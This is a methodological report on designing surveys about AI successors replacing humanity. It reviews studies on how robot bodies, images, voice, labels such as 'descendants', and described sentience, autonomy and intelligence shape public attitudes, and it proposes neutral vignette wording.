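The comparison with moral judgment is probably the most important one for someone writing a vignette about AI successors. Acting on moral judgments to a great extent had 1.5 times the effect of a human-like body. If replacement judgments follow the same pattern, saying that the successors care about right and wrong will affect answers more than changing their body. Comparing a humanoid robot described as kind with a computer program described only as powerful would then be a poor test of the body's effect, because the two descriptions also differ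 in moral character.

Respondents had to choose one of the two beings every time, including those who think that harming any machine is like denting a car, so the AMCE of 0.159 doesn't mean that an extra 16 per cent of people think it wrong to harm a human-like robot. It could come from many people who lean slightly towards human-like bodies or from a minority who choose them every time.

It is less clear why the body mattered. People may take a human-like body as a sign of a mind, or they may favour whatever resembles them. Ladak and colleagues think the first explanation is less likely, because the descriptions already covered many signs of a mind, such as expressing emotions and avoiding damage. But each description included only seven of the 11 features, so about four in ten of the respondents who read about a body read nothing about whether the being expressed emotions, and they were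 free to guess. If the second explanation is right, it matters a good deal for successors, because human-looking machines might win some acceptance as members of the family even from respondents who think the machines feel nothing.

Other work suggests that appearance does affect belief in machine minds, though that belief is generally low. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cites a finding by Vuong and colleagues that people who interact with an AI with human-like physical features are more likely to believe it can feel emotional pain and pleasure. This is a correlation, and people who already believe robots have feelings may seek out human-like ones.

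*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a tougher test by Ladak and Caviola. Participants got to know Emma, who was warm, friendly and indistinguishable from a typical human in looks, behaviour and emotional expression. After learning that she was an advanced AI, they judged her at most as sentient as an ant and significantly less sentient than a chimpanzee. Participants attributed little sentience even to a cyborg Emma with a biological body and an exact digital replica of a human brain on a chip. Among the existing AIs covered in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), respondents attributed the most experience to a robot dog called Jennie, but still far less than to an ant.

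These results limit how strong the concern route can be. People may attribute much more mind to an AI with a human-like body than to other AIs and still think it has hardly any. If respondents think the humanoid successors feel slightly less than ants do, they have little reason to regard the successors' happiness as compensation for the loss of humanity.

### Caring about a robot without wanting it to inherit the Earth

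People can feel moral concern for a being without accepting it as a replacement for humanity. Most people think it wrong to torture a chimpanzee, but they would presumably object to chimpanzees taking humanity's place. Someone who thinks humanoid robots deserve legal protection might even oppose building a population of them for that reason, because the robots could suffer.

Respondents in the conjoint experiment also chose between two AIs at a time, never between an AI and a human, and no human lost anything whichever AI they chose. A judgment about replacement, by contrast, concerns a whole population of AIs taking humans' place in the world.

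LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* describes an experiment in which Nijssen, Paulus and colleagues asked people whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot humanised to various degrees, or a clearly mechanical robot. According to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), the dilemma became harder the more human the robot seemed. When the researchers presented the robot as a conscious being with thoughts, pain and emotions, participants were less likely to sacrifice it for the anonymous humans.

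Some people apparently choose to save a robot over several humans, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they are closer to accepting replacement. People also hesitate to sacrifice one human to save five, though few of them think that one life is worth more than five. Much of this hesitation comes from reluctance to do the sacrificing themselves. Participants who spare the robot may likewise not want to be the ones who destroy it. They wouldn't face that choice in a vignette in which humans die out peacefully.

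*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which draws on the AIMS survey, found that Americans felt more socially connected to human-like and animal-like AIs than to AIs in general, and were more concerned about their treatment. Respondents tended to agree with basic protections for AIs, but 47.9 per cent also agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". People can evidently want to protect AIs without trusting them, so a survey designer can't use a moral concern score as a substitute for a judgment about replacement.

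### Eeriness and the blurred line between human and machine

The threat route consists of a feeling of eeriness when looking at a particular robot and a worry about how such robots affect the status of humans. The two are easy to confuse.

In 1970, Masahiro Mori proposed the *uncanny valley*, the idea that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the likeness is close but imperfect, when the robots seem eerie and liking drops sharply. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, calls the earlier findings on this effect inconclusive.

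Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed in *Feeling robots and human zombies* that human-like robots are unnerving because people see a mind in them. They showed 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of Kaspar, a child-like robot, moving around. Half saw its face, and the others saw it from behind, with only wiring and electrical parts visible. On a scale from 1 to 5, the group that saw the face rated Kaspar as more unnerving (1.77 against 1.32) and more capable of feeling pain and fear (1.71 against 1.30). The two groups gave similar ratings of its ability to plan or control itself.

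The difference in eeriness is moderately large by the usual standards (*d* is about 0.65), but both averages are close to "not at all", so Kaspar's face made people only slightly uneasy. The experimenters knew which video each person was watching and could have unintentionally influenced the answers. The back view also differs from the front view in more than human likeness, because exposed wiring may itself discourage people from thinking that the robot has feelings.

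If the explanation is right, the concern route and the threat route both start when the face makes people think the robot can feel, which gives them a reason to care about it and a reason to find it creepy. In a second experiment by Gray and Wegner, people who read that a supercomputer could feel hunger and fear also found it unnerving, which showed that a body isn't necessary. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found, in experiments with short texts about a new generation of robots, that robots able to feel seemed eerier than robots able to plan.

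Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, studied the worry about human standing. They started from a finding about human groups: people want their own group to be different from others and feel threatened when the boundary blurs. Robots that look too much like humans might have the same effect on the boundary around humanity. They compared photographs of three types of robot:

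- *Mechanical robots* such as a four-legged explorer, with no resemblance to humans.
- *Humanoids*, which walk on two legs and have a head and arms but are visibly machines.
- *Androids*, built as copies of a human body, with skin and hair.

In their first study, 182 Italians each saw one robot and rated its "damage to humans and to human identity" on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating averaged four items: that the robot lessens the value of human existence, could damage relations between people, could easily serve evil ends, and will soon control humans. In the second study, 51 psychology students, all but two of them women, rated all three types. Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *I, Robot*, then repeated the comparison three times with students, using new pictures the third time. These are the average damage ratings:

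| Study | Respondents | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and colleagues, study 1 | 182 | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Ferrari and colleagues, study 2 | 51 | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Müller and colleagues, study 1 | 55 | 2.02 | 2.56 | 4.12 |
| Müller and colleagues, study 2 | 60 | 1.97 | 2.60 | 4.03 |
| Müller and colleagues, study 3 | 67 | 2.11 | 2.60 | 4.57 |

Androids were rated the most damaging all five times. The difference between mechanical robots and humanoids is small, at most 0.63 points. The difference between humanoids and androids is always larger, and it exceeds 1.4 points in the replications. A designer who asks whether "a humanoid robot" threatens people therefore has to say how human it looks, because androids evoke most of this threat and a metal figure with a head and arms evokes little.

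The study in the first row is the best guide for a survey about successors because it is the only one in which each person saw a single type of robot. In the other studies, each respondent rated all three types, and the contrast between them probably widened the gap. In the first-row study, the gap between the android and the mechanical robot is 1.04 points (*d* ≈ 0.74). All three averages in that study are well below the midpoint of 4, so people mostly disagreed that the robots were damaging. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that respondents on average expected androids to have a negative impact on humans, but this fits only their second study.

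The item about robots soon controlling humans is the closest this research comes to succession. Ferrari and colleagues found a similar pattern for all four items, so people were more inclined to believe robots would soon control humans when the robot looked human. This belief is a prediction, and it may lower acceptance of a successor, for instance if respondents doubt that the handover was voluntary. Nobody has tested this.

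Both teams also asked why androids seemed threatening. In the first Italian study, ratings of how human the robot looked, but not ratings of its capacity to feel, statistically accounted for the difference in damage ratings. Müller and colleagues likewise found a consistent role for appearance and an inconsistent one for perceived mind. Both teams measured beliefs about harm to humanity, whereas Gray and Wegner measured a creepy feeling, which may explain why the two teams' findings seem to conflict with theirs.

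The evidence for appearance is also weaker than it seems, because one of the three items that measured it was "I think the robot looks too much like a human". The words "too much" make the item measure disapproval as well as appearance, so it would correlate with the damage ratings even if appearance itself had no effect.

In the replications, androids scored highest on perceived experience as well as on damage, which makes it harder to separate the two routes neatly. In the second study, average ratings of experience rose from 1.57 for mechanical robots to 2.58 for humanoids and 3.95 for androids. Within each type of robot, respondents who saw more capacity to feel also tended to see slightly more damage, though only half of the correlations, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.49, were statistically significant. A person who thinks a successor can feel may therefore be both more concerned for it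 and more resistant to it.

In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a robot's appearance from the effect of what people know about it. They showed 204 people a photograph of either an uncanny present-day robot or a human. They told some of those who saw the human that it was a human, and the others that it was an advanced humanoid robot. Both groups saw the same photograph, so any difference between them had to come from what they were told. People felt less comfortable about interacting with the human described as a robot than with the one described as a human, but more comfortable than with the present-day robot.

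So a flawless appearance would probably remove the eeriness that comes from waxy skin or dead eyes, but not the discomfort people feel because the android is a machine. If a survey about the year 2500 uses a photograph of a current android, respondents may therefore dislike the successor because of flaws in current robotics, such as eyelids that look wrong.

In later experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, participants denied that perfect robots had qualities such as a soul or consciousness, largely because the robots had no biological origin. When the robots did hazardous work, participants were less willing to grant that they could understand being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them. De Freitas and colleagues interpret this to mean that people deny robots a mind when it suits them. Respondents who want humanity to keep its place have a motive to decide that AI successors have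 no mind. If they act on that motive, a low rating of the successor's mind may be a result of rejecting replacement rather than a cause.

### Pictures, video and voice

The conjoint experiment and the photograph studies seem to conflict, since a human-like body increased concern for the AI in the first and raised fears in the others. They measured different things, but they also presented the body differently. Respondents who read the words "human-like physical body" could imagine somebody pleasant, while those who saw a photograph of the Geminoid DK android had to react to that particular face. Verbal descriptions may therefore be more likely to evoke concern, and pictures of existing androids a sense of threat. No study found has compared the two directly.

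Pictures also differ in things other than human likeness, such as age, sex, facial expression and background. Müller and colleagues suspect that this is one reason their results for perceived mind changed when they switched to new pictures, which were all full-body shots with better-matched backgrounds. Humanoids got clearly higher ratings for experience than mechanical robots with the old pictures, but the ratings were practically equal (2.07 and 2.10) with the new ones, in which the mechanical robots also had heads and arms. A survey with only one picture of each type could easily have found either result, so a fair comparison needs many pictures of each.

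Video adds movement, which may make human-looking robots more disturbing. Müller and colleagues describe this as a *prediction error*, in which the face leads viewers to expect smooth biological motion and the machine's jerky motion then disturbs them. The Kaspar experiment used video in both groups, so it shows the effect of a visible face in a moving robot but not the effect of movement. Ferrari and colleagues mention a Japanese study by Kamide and colleagues in which 900 people commented on videos of humanoids and androids in everyday situations. Many feared that the robots would serve evil purposes or threaten human identity. The Italians who saw only photographs had similar fears.

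People may react differently to meeting a robot than to seeing one on a screen. Ferrari and colleagues cite observations of 24 people who interacted with an android, in which 45 of 70 comments included positive feelings. The group was small, there was no comparison group, and visitors may be polite about an exhibit. Virtual reality falls between seeing a robot on a screen and meeting one. Ratajczyk's doctoral thesis examined the uncanny valley in virtual reality and on a screen, along with people's belief that human nature is unique. De Freitas and colleagues cite the finding that a stronger belief in human uniqueness worsens negative reactions to human-like robots. A survey on successors could easily include a question about that belief.

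Voice has the least evidence, because none of these experiments varied it on its own. The closest result is the AMCE of 0.113 for an AI that communicates in human language to a great extent, compared with not at all. This result is about language ability rather than voice, since a text-only chatbot would also qualify.

The gap matters most for successors without a body. Millions of people already talk to bodiless assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which have human-sounding voices. If a survey introduces its software successor in a recording with a warm female voice, it may restore much of the human likeness that the designer removed by leaving out the body. A voice may also suggest a single individual when the vignette is about billions of programs. If the robot version is a video with speech and the software version is silent text, the comparison measures the effect of speech as much as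 the effect of having a body.

The simple solution is to leave out audio and have everyone read the same text, with or without a picture. A researcher interested in the voice could have one group read a short message from the successors, a second hear it in a plainly synthetic voice and a third hear it in a recorded human voice. The researcher would tell half of each group that the speaker has a human-like body and the other half that it has no body. If the human voice raises acceptance only for the successor with no body, it is probably making up for the missing face.

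### What the two routes predict

The difference in acceptance between a successor with a body and one without can be written as a sum:

$$\Delta = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + c$$

Here *a*₁ is how much the body raises perceived experience, and *b*₁ is how much acceptance rises with each point of perceived experience. *a*₂ is how much the body raises threat, and *b*₂, presumably negative, is how much acceptance changes with each point of threat. The term *c* covers the body's other effects on acceptance, including any favouritism towards successors that look like us.

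In an invented example, a visibly mechanical humanoid scores 0.8 points higher than software on perceived experience and 0.6 points higher on threat, with *b*₁ at 0.3, *b*₂ at −0.4 and *c* at zero. The concern route adds 0.24 points of acceptance and the threat route subtracts 0.24, so the survey shows no difference and its author might report that bodies don't matter. With the same coefficients, an android that scores 1.6 points higher than software on experience and 2.0 higher on threat gains 0.48 points and loses 0.80, which leaves it 0.32 points less acceptable than software. Two strong reactions could therefore cancel out and produce a null result, and a body could make no difference in one survey and a clear difference in another.

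If only one route were at work, the predictions would be simple:

| Successor | Acceptance if only concern matters | Acceptance if only threat matters |
|---|---|---|
| Android that could pass for a human | Highest | Lowest |
| Humanoid with visible machinery | In between | In between, closer to software |
| Software without a body | Lowest | Highest |
| Abstract description, "advanced AI" | Depends on the form respondents imagine | Depends on the form respondents imagine |

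The prediction for software under the threat route is the least certain entry. The photograph studies show that androids seem more threatening than wheeled robots, but they had no condition without a body, so they don't show that software seems harmless. Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues, in *EASP Seedcorn Grant Report*, distinguish *realistic threat*, to people's jobs, safety and health, from *identity threat*, to what makes a group unique. Software can pose both kinds of threat without a body, since it can take jobs and can challenge human uniqueness by, for example, writing poetry or proving theorems. Respondents who worry mainly about losing control may even prefer a robot, because it is in one place and might have an off switch.

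The abstract version doesn't give a clean test either, because respondents may picture any of the other three successors. It is still worth including because many surveys describe AI successors this way.

The most informative comparison is between the android and the visibly mechanical humanoid. Both have heads, arms and legs, so they differ mainly in human likeness, and threat ratings rose most between these two. Higher acceptance of the android than of the humanoid would mean that concern or favouritism outweighs threat, and lower acceptance would mean the reverse. Acceptance could also be highest for the humanoid, since a metal body with a face might evoke some concern while adding little threat.

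The direction of the effect alone doesn't prove the mechanism. Neither do ratings of mind and threat collected in the same survey, because respondents who dislike replacement may adjust those ratings to match. A better test is to tell all groups the same thing about whether the successors can feel. If the human-like body's advantage came from concern for successors that seem able to feel, it should then shrink towards zero, provided that respondents believe the text. An advantage that persists would point to favouritism.

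To block the threat route, the researcher keeps the android's human face but makes the boundary between human and machine visible. Ferrari and colleagues suggest a distinctive mark such as a tattoo or a particular dress, though they doubt this would be enough, since a mix of human and mechanical features can itself be disturbing. If respondents find marked androids more acceptable than unmarked ones but rate the minds of both the same, the blurred boundary was at least part of the problem.

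Replacement scenarios also allow a test that research on everyday robots does not. Part of the worry about androids is that they could pass as human, but they could fool nobody after the last human had died. A researcher could describe the same android successors in two futures, one in which they run the world while a few million humans live among them and one in which no humans remain. If fear of impostors drives the threat route, the android's disadvantage compared with the metal humanoid should be large in the first future and mostly gone in the second. If it is just as large in the second, people probably object to the human likeness itself.

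## Choosing the label and describing the successor's mind

Even without pictures or voices, a survey designer has to name the AI successor and say what, if anything, it thinks or feels. "Our mind children have settled the galaxy" and "Autonomous computer programs now run on machines around other stars" could describe the same AIs, but the first wording makes them sound like family and the second like an uncorrected software fault.

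Several teams have tested how words like these change people's opinions about workplace software, the moral treatment of AIs or the dangers of AI. No published experiment seems to have tested this with a question about replacement.

### AI, robot, digital mind or species

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave 397 people, most of them in Britain, one of ten terms for a system that makes decisions or helps with them. They added no description, so respondents had only the word to go on. Respondents then rated the thing on scales from 1 to 5. These are the averages for five of the terms:

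| Term | Has a clear picture or shape | Humans can control it | Has a human-like mind | Is capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.89 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Robot | 3.46 | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Computer program | 2.91 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Computer | 4.19 | 4.22 | 1.65 | 4.23 |
| Algorithm | 2.41 | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 |

People pictured a "robot" more clearly than an "artificial intelligence" (*d* ≈ 0.7). But they also credited the robot with less of a mind, such as intentions, free will and emotions, and thought it easier to control (*d* ≈ 0.6), perhaps because they were thinking of factory arms and vacuum cleaners. A survey that compares "robots" with "AI" to learn whether a body matters therefore also changes how much mind and controllability people attribute to the successor, and they may well attribute less mind to the version with a body.

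Only about 40 people rated each term, and they did so before ChatGPT existed. The exact averages have probably shifted since then, especially for "artificial intelligence", which respondents rated as less familiar than "algorithm".

In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues asked 622 people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they would trust a decision-maker. In one story, the decision-maker assigned maintenance jobs in a factory, and in the other it evaluated customer service workers from recordings of their calls.

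| Decision-maker | Trust in evaluating workers | Trust in assigning jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |

Among the machines, people trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" most with evaluating workers and least with assigning jobs. A label's effect can therefore vary with the task, and in a vignette about successors it could depend on whether they are governing a planet or repairing it.

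Langer and colleagues partly repeated an earlier study by Lee, which found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. They got the same result with "computer program" and "robot". With "artificial intelligence", "automated system" and "sophisticated statistical model", people trusted the machine significantly less than the manager. The choice of noun can evidently change a study's conclusion. But it can't fully explain the difference here, because Langer and colleagues also didn't get Lee's result with "algorithm", the word Lee had used.

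The noun used for the system made no significant difference when respondents compared the system with a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led respondents to read every term as "not a human". A survey question about replacement also compares machines with humans, so the choice of noun may matter less there than it does for workplace software.

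Switching nouns partway through a survey is a separate problem. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), the AIMS survey used "robots/AIs", "AI systems", "AI", "LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots) and "chatbots". Different nouns can make sense when the questions concern different technologies. But in a survey about successors, if a respondent accepts "AI" in one question and rejects "robots" in the next, her answers may differ because of what was asked or because the new word made her picture a different machine.

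"Digital mind" and "species" are harder to assess because no experiment found for this report has tested either label. Calling the successor a "digital mind" implies that it has a mind. Some researchers also use the term for systems that only seem to have mental capacities, which could include machines that feel nothing, but respondents won't know about this broader definition.

"Species" is odd for a different reason, because AIs don't mate or belong to a branch of the tree of life. The word suggests that they do something comparable, and that their arrival continues a history in which species have always died out and made room for others. Larry Page's remark about the next step in evolution relies on the same idea. But people also talk about invasive species, so the word might make replacement seem more natural to some respondents and more like a conquest to others.

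### Calling AIs our descendants

Moravec titled his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and people who look forward to AI successors still use family terms for them, such as "offspring", "heirs" and "descendants". The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that "descendants" is literally correct.

According to Hanson, evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AIs as descendants. The obvious objection is that AIs are descendants only metaphorically, because they have no DNA and aren't members of *Homo sapiens*.

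Hanson replies that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. Selection happens whenever things tend to cause similar later things that share this tendency. Genes are one way to do this, but people also copy each other's behaviour, and he thinks this cultural evolution has driven most human change for hundreds of thousands of years. In this sense, a novel can be a descendant of its author, and a computer virus a descendant of its programmer. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically descendants too.

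Hanson accepts that the pebbles aren't worth much, since they share few features with you and soon stop rolling. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, need our support the most, hurt our other descendants the least and seem likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs do well by these criteria because they are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can.

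Readers of the essay objected that "descendant" comes from evolutionary biology, where it means biological offspring and their offspring, and that few biologists would accept Hanson's wider sense. They also objected that the definition doesn't settle whether anybody should care about AI successors. People care about their children because of instincts and traditions that developed before AIs existed, and this concern doesn't automatically extend to whatever else is called a descendant. One reader added that people rarely value descendants as such. They are attached to particular people, and to humanity because of shared traits such as human-like experience.

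The objection about caring is the stronger one, because if a pebble can be a descendant, being a descendant is not by itself a reason for concern. Any such reason has to come from Hanson's further criteria. One of these is hurting other descendants as little as possible. AIs that pushed humans aside would do very badly on that criterion, so someone could accept Hanson's definition and still think that replacement would be terrible.

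In a survey, most respondents will read "descendants" in its everyday sense, and it is right for children to outlive their parents. An item that says "our AI descendants will take our place" therefore suggests that the replacement is acceptable. Some respondents will also misunderstand the item, imagining great-grandchildren with brain implants and approving of them. "Heirs" and "inherit the Earth" have a similar problem, since an heir is normally entitled to the property. One reader of Hanson's essay preferred to compare AIs to alien invaders, which would bias a survey just as badly in the other direction.

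A researcher can test the effect of the word "descendants" by having half the respondents read about "AI systems, the descendants of humanity" and the other half about "AI systems, which humans first built". Both phrases mention the human origin, so a difference in acceptance would come from the suggestion of kinship. Alternatively, the researcher could leave family words out of the vignette, collect the replacement judgments, and only then ask whether respondents would call these AIs descendants of humanity, since some may call them descendants and still reject them.

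### Feeling and self-direction

Stories about AI tend to give machines both *sentience*, the capacity to feel, and *autonomy*, the capacity to govern themselves. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 Americans.

Every participant read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up. Each version described Corion's autonomy and sentience through a list of seven statements and a short story about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time, and when the breeze came, it turned on and read about wind instead of doing its calculations. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The sentient Corion felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze and remained content long afterwards, while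 the non-sentient one felt nothing. In every version, Corion's boss then blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

Experiment 1 varied only autonomy (254 people), and Experiment 2 varied only sentience (256 people). Experiments 3 and 4 (741 and 1,451 people) combined the autonomy and sentience descriptions in all four possible ways. Respondents rated Corion's mind and then answered questions about "robots/AIs" in general. These covered whether AIs deserve good treatment, whether fairness considerations apply to them, whether they may harm people, and whether respondents would support bans on advanced AI.

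The table shows the effects as *d*. The values for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published *F* statistics, using *d* ≈ 2√(*F*/*df*), where *df* is the error degrees of freedom. Parentheses mark effects that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Autonomy, Exp. 1 | Autonomy, Exp. 3 | Autonomy, Exp. 4 | Sentience, Exp. 2 | Sentience, Exp. 3 | Sentience, Exp. 4 |
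|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | (0.24) | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | (0.14) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| AIs may harm people | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | (about 0) | (about 0) |
| Support for bans | (0.12) | (about 0) | (about 0) | 0.30 | −0.15 | (about 0) |

Reading that Corion could feel raised ratings of its mind by about two standard deviations, but raised moral concern for AIs by only a quarter to two fifths of a standard deviation. However, the concern questions were about all robots and AIs, and only Corion had been described as able to feel. A respondent could therefore think that Corion deserved respect without thinking that other machines did. A survey about successors asks about the same AIs it describes, so stating that they can feel might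 have a larger effect there.

Describing an AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, though the effect was tiny in the largest one. Describing it as sentient did so only in Experiment 2, where the text didn't say how autonomous Corion was. Respondents there seem to have inferred autonomy from sentience, because reading about Corion's feelings raised their ratings of its autonomy by *d* = 1.64. In Experiments 3 and 4, where the text covered both capacities, this effect fell to a little over 0.4, and the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared. An AI with feelings may have seemed harmful mainly because people assumed that it was also autonomous.

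Pauketat and colleagues consider this explanation likely, and exploratory analyses of Experiment 4 support it. They also mention that Experiment 3 ran after ChatGPT's release, when the news about AI was different. The results for bans varied across experiments, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

Averaged over all 42 effects in the four experiments, sentience had a larger effect (*d* = 0.90, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.59 to 1.22) than autonomy (*d* = 0.70, 0.38 to 1.01). These averages are much higher than most of the effects in the table because they include ratings of how sentient and autonomous Corion was, on which the descriptions naturally had huge effects. Sentience still had the larger average effect when Pauketat and colleagues left those ratings out. But the averages also combine moral concern with fear of harm, so they show how strongly people react to each capacity,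 not whether they would welcome an AI that has it.

On this evidence, describing a successor as able to feel should gain it some moral concern without making it seem much more threatening, as long as the text also specifies how autonomous it is. It should gain slightly less concern and seem a little more dangerous if it is described as directing itself.

A successor that replaces humanity has to be autonomous, because an AI that waits for someone to switch it on can't run a civilisation after everyone has died. The relevant comparison is therefore whether or not an autonomous AI can also feel. In Experiment 3, people who read about an autonomous Corion showed more concern for the treatment of AIs if it could also feel, and didn't see significantly more harm. Experiment 4 was less encouraging, since the Corion with both capacities didn't produce the most concern. Either capacity alone produced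 most of the gain in concern.

### Verbs borrowed from people

A writer can make an AI sound human without claiming that it has feelings, for example by saying in passing that "nobody knows how it thinks". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such *anthropomorphic language*, which attributes human characteristics to machines, changes people's views.

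In the main part of the experiment, 718 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The excerpts were about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. The researchers edited each set into two versions, one stating that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

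The questions fell into five groups: who is responsible when the use of AI leads to harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether AI will match or replace human workers such as doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. For each outcome, Hou and colleagues compared the change in the two groups:

$$\delta = (\bar{Y}_{\text{after, human-like}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before, human-like}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{after, plain}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{before, plain}})$$

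Here *Ȳ* is a group's average answer. If everyone becomes gloomier after thinking about AI for half an hour, the subtraction removes that shift and leaves the change due to the wording.

Hou and colleagues analysed their results with *Bayes factors*, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on that question. Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading, and the human-like articles didn't clearly lead them to use more human-like language.

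To test whether opinions about AI can change in a single session, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing (37). So a text can change opinions within an hour, and its content seems to matter more than its style. But even these articles had no clear effect on beliefs about losing control, so it is hardly surprising that changing a few verbs had no clear effect either.

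Human-like verbs may still affect judgments in a vignette about AI successors. Hou and colleagues' participants could weigh the wording against years of experience with chatbots or film recommendations, whereas nobody has met an AI successor. Langer and colleagues argue that people rely on whatever stands out in a description when they know little else about a system. Hou and colleagues also didn't ask whether AIs have minds or deserve moral concern, the beliefs that human-like verbs seem most likely to change.

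Some verbs imply that the AIs have an inner life. "The AIs longed to see Mars" does this, whereas "The AIs decided to build a base on Mars" could describe machines that feel nothing, since people also say that a chess program decided to sacrifice a rook. A survey designer can use verbs like "decided" fairly freely, provided that every version uses them, but should treat verbs like "longed" as claims about sentience.

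### What people infer from intelligence

The word "advanced" in "advanced AI" describes only ability, but respondents seem to infer character from it. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, examined this inference in nine studies with about 3,900 people in Britain.

In the first, 331 people read one of two forecasts that cited experts. According to one, AI is likely to become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human. According to the other, AI could never become smart in the way humans are, and chatbots merely repeat words without understanding them. Neither text mentioned morality. Respondents then rated what AI would be like in the near future, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much):

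| Rating | Limited intelligence | High intelligence | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 4.21 | 6.13 | 1.47 |
| Moral | 2.57 | 3.20 | 0.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.26 | 3.80 | 0.40 |
| Dangerous | 4.05 | 5.08 | 0.70 |

The people who read about highly intelligent AI expected it to be more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous, than the other group did. These expectations don't necessarily conflict, since a powerful AI could mean well and still harm people by accident. Both groups expected AI to be less moral than the average human.

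How much intelligence increases perceived danger depends on what the intelligence is used for. In another study, 374 people read about OmegaAI, an invented system that had either identified a promising vaccine or produced nonsense. People trusted the successful version more (*d* = 1.13) and rated it slightly less dangerous (4.07 versus 4.39), though the Bayes factor for danger was inconclusive. Because finding a vaccine is a good deed as well as a sign of intelligence, Myers and Everett described intelligence in more general terms from then on.

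Respondents in later studies were told to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. They still expected a more intelligent AI to understand morality better. They also expected it to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, though this effect was smaller. This second expectation conflicts with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any goals. Not all philosophers accept the thesis. If there are moral truths, and if understanding them is enough to motivate someone, then a sufficiently intelligent machine might be good. Survey designers don't have to settle this, but they should expect some respondents to assume that a "superintelligent" AI is also wise.

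This could distort a comparison between two depictions. Suppose one version describes humanoid robots as "intelligent machines" and the other describes programs as "superintelligent AI". The stronger adjective may make the programs more acceptable because they sound wiser, or less acceptable because they sound more dangerous. The two reactions could also cancel each other out, as concern and threat could with bodies.

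Stating the successor's values directly should help. In a third study, Myers and Everett asked 362 people to rate OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough. When the breakthrough made it more intelligent, its morality rating rose only from 3.22 to 3.46. When the breakthrough made it more moral, that rating rose from 3.18 to 5.08, and its general intelligence rating barely changed. People apparently rely much more on what the text says about character than on what they can guess from ability. In Ladak and colleagues' conjoint experiment, acting on moral judgments affected concern for AIs more than having a human-like body did, which also suggests describing character in a separate sentence.

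### Wordings that assume less

A description like this one would avoid most of these problems:

> AI systems, which humans first built, now exist in place of humans. They set their own goals, and nobody else directs them. They do the work that human scientists, artists and officials used to do. They keep their agreements and treat each other fairly. [*They feel pleasure far more often than pain.* / *They feel neither pleasure nor pain.*]

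"AI systems" is the most neutral noun because it doesn't imply that the successor has a particular shape, a mind or a place in natural history. The plural also keeps respondents from imagining a single giant computer. The term still carries associations, as Langer and colleagues' results for "artificial intelligence" show, but newspapers and lawmakers use it, so the answers will bear on the public debate. A researcher can test the noun's effect by showing a random quarter of the sample "computer programs" instead.

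The phrase "which humans first built" replaces the family words because Hanson and his critics agree that humans build AIs but disagree about whether that makes AIs our descendants. Respondents can decide that for themselves.

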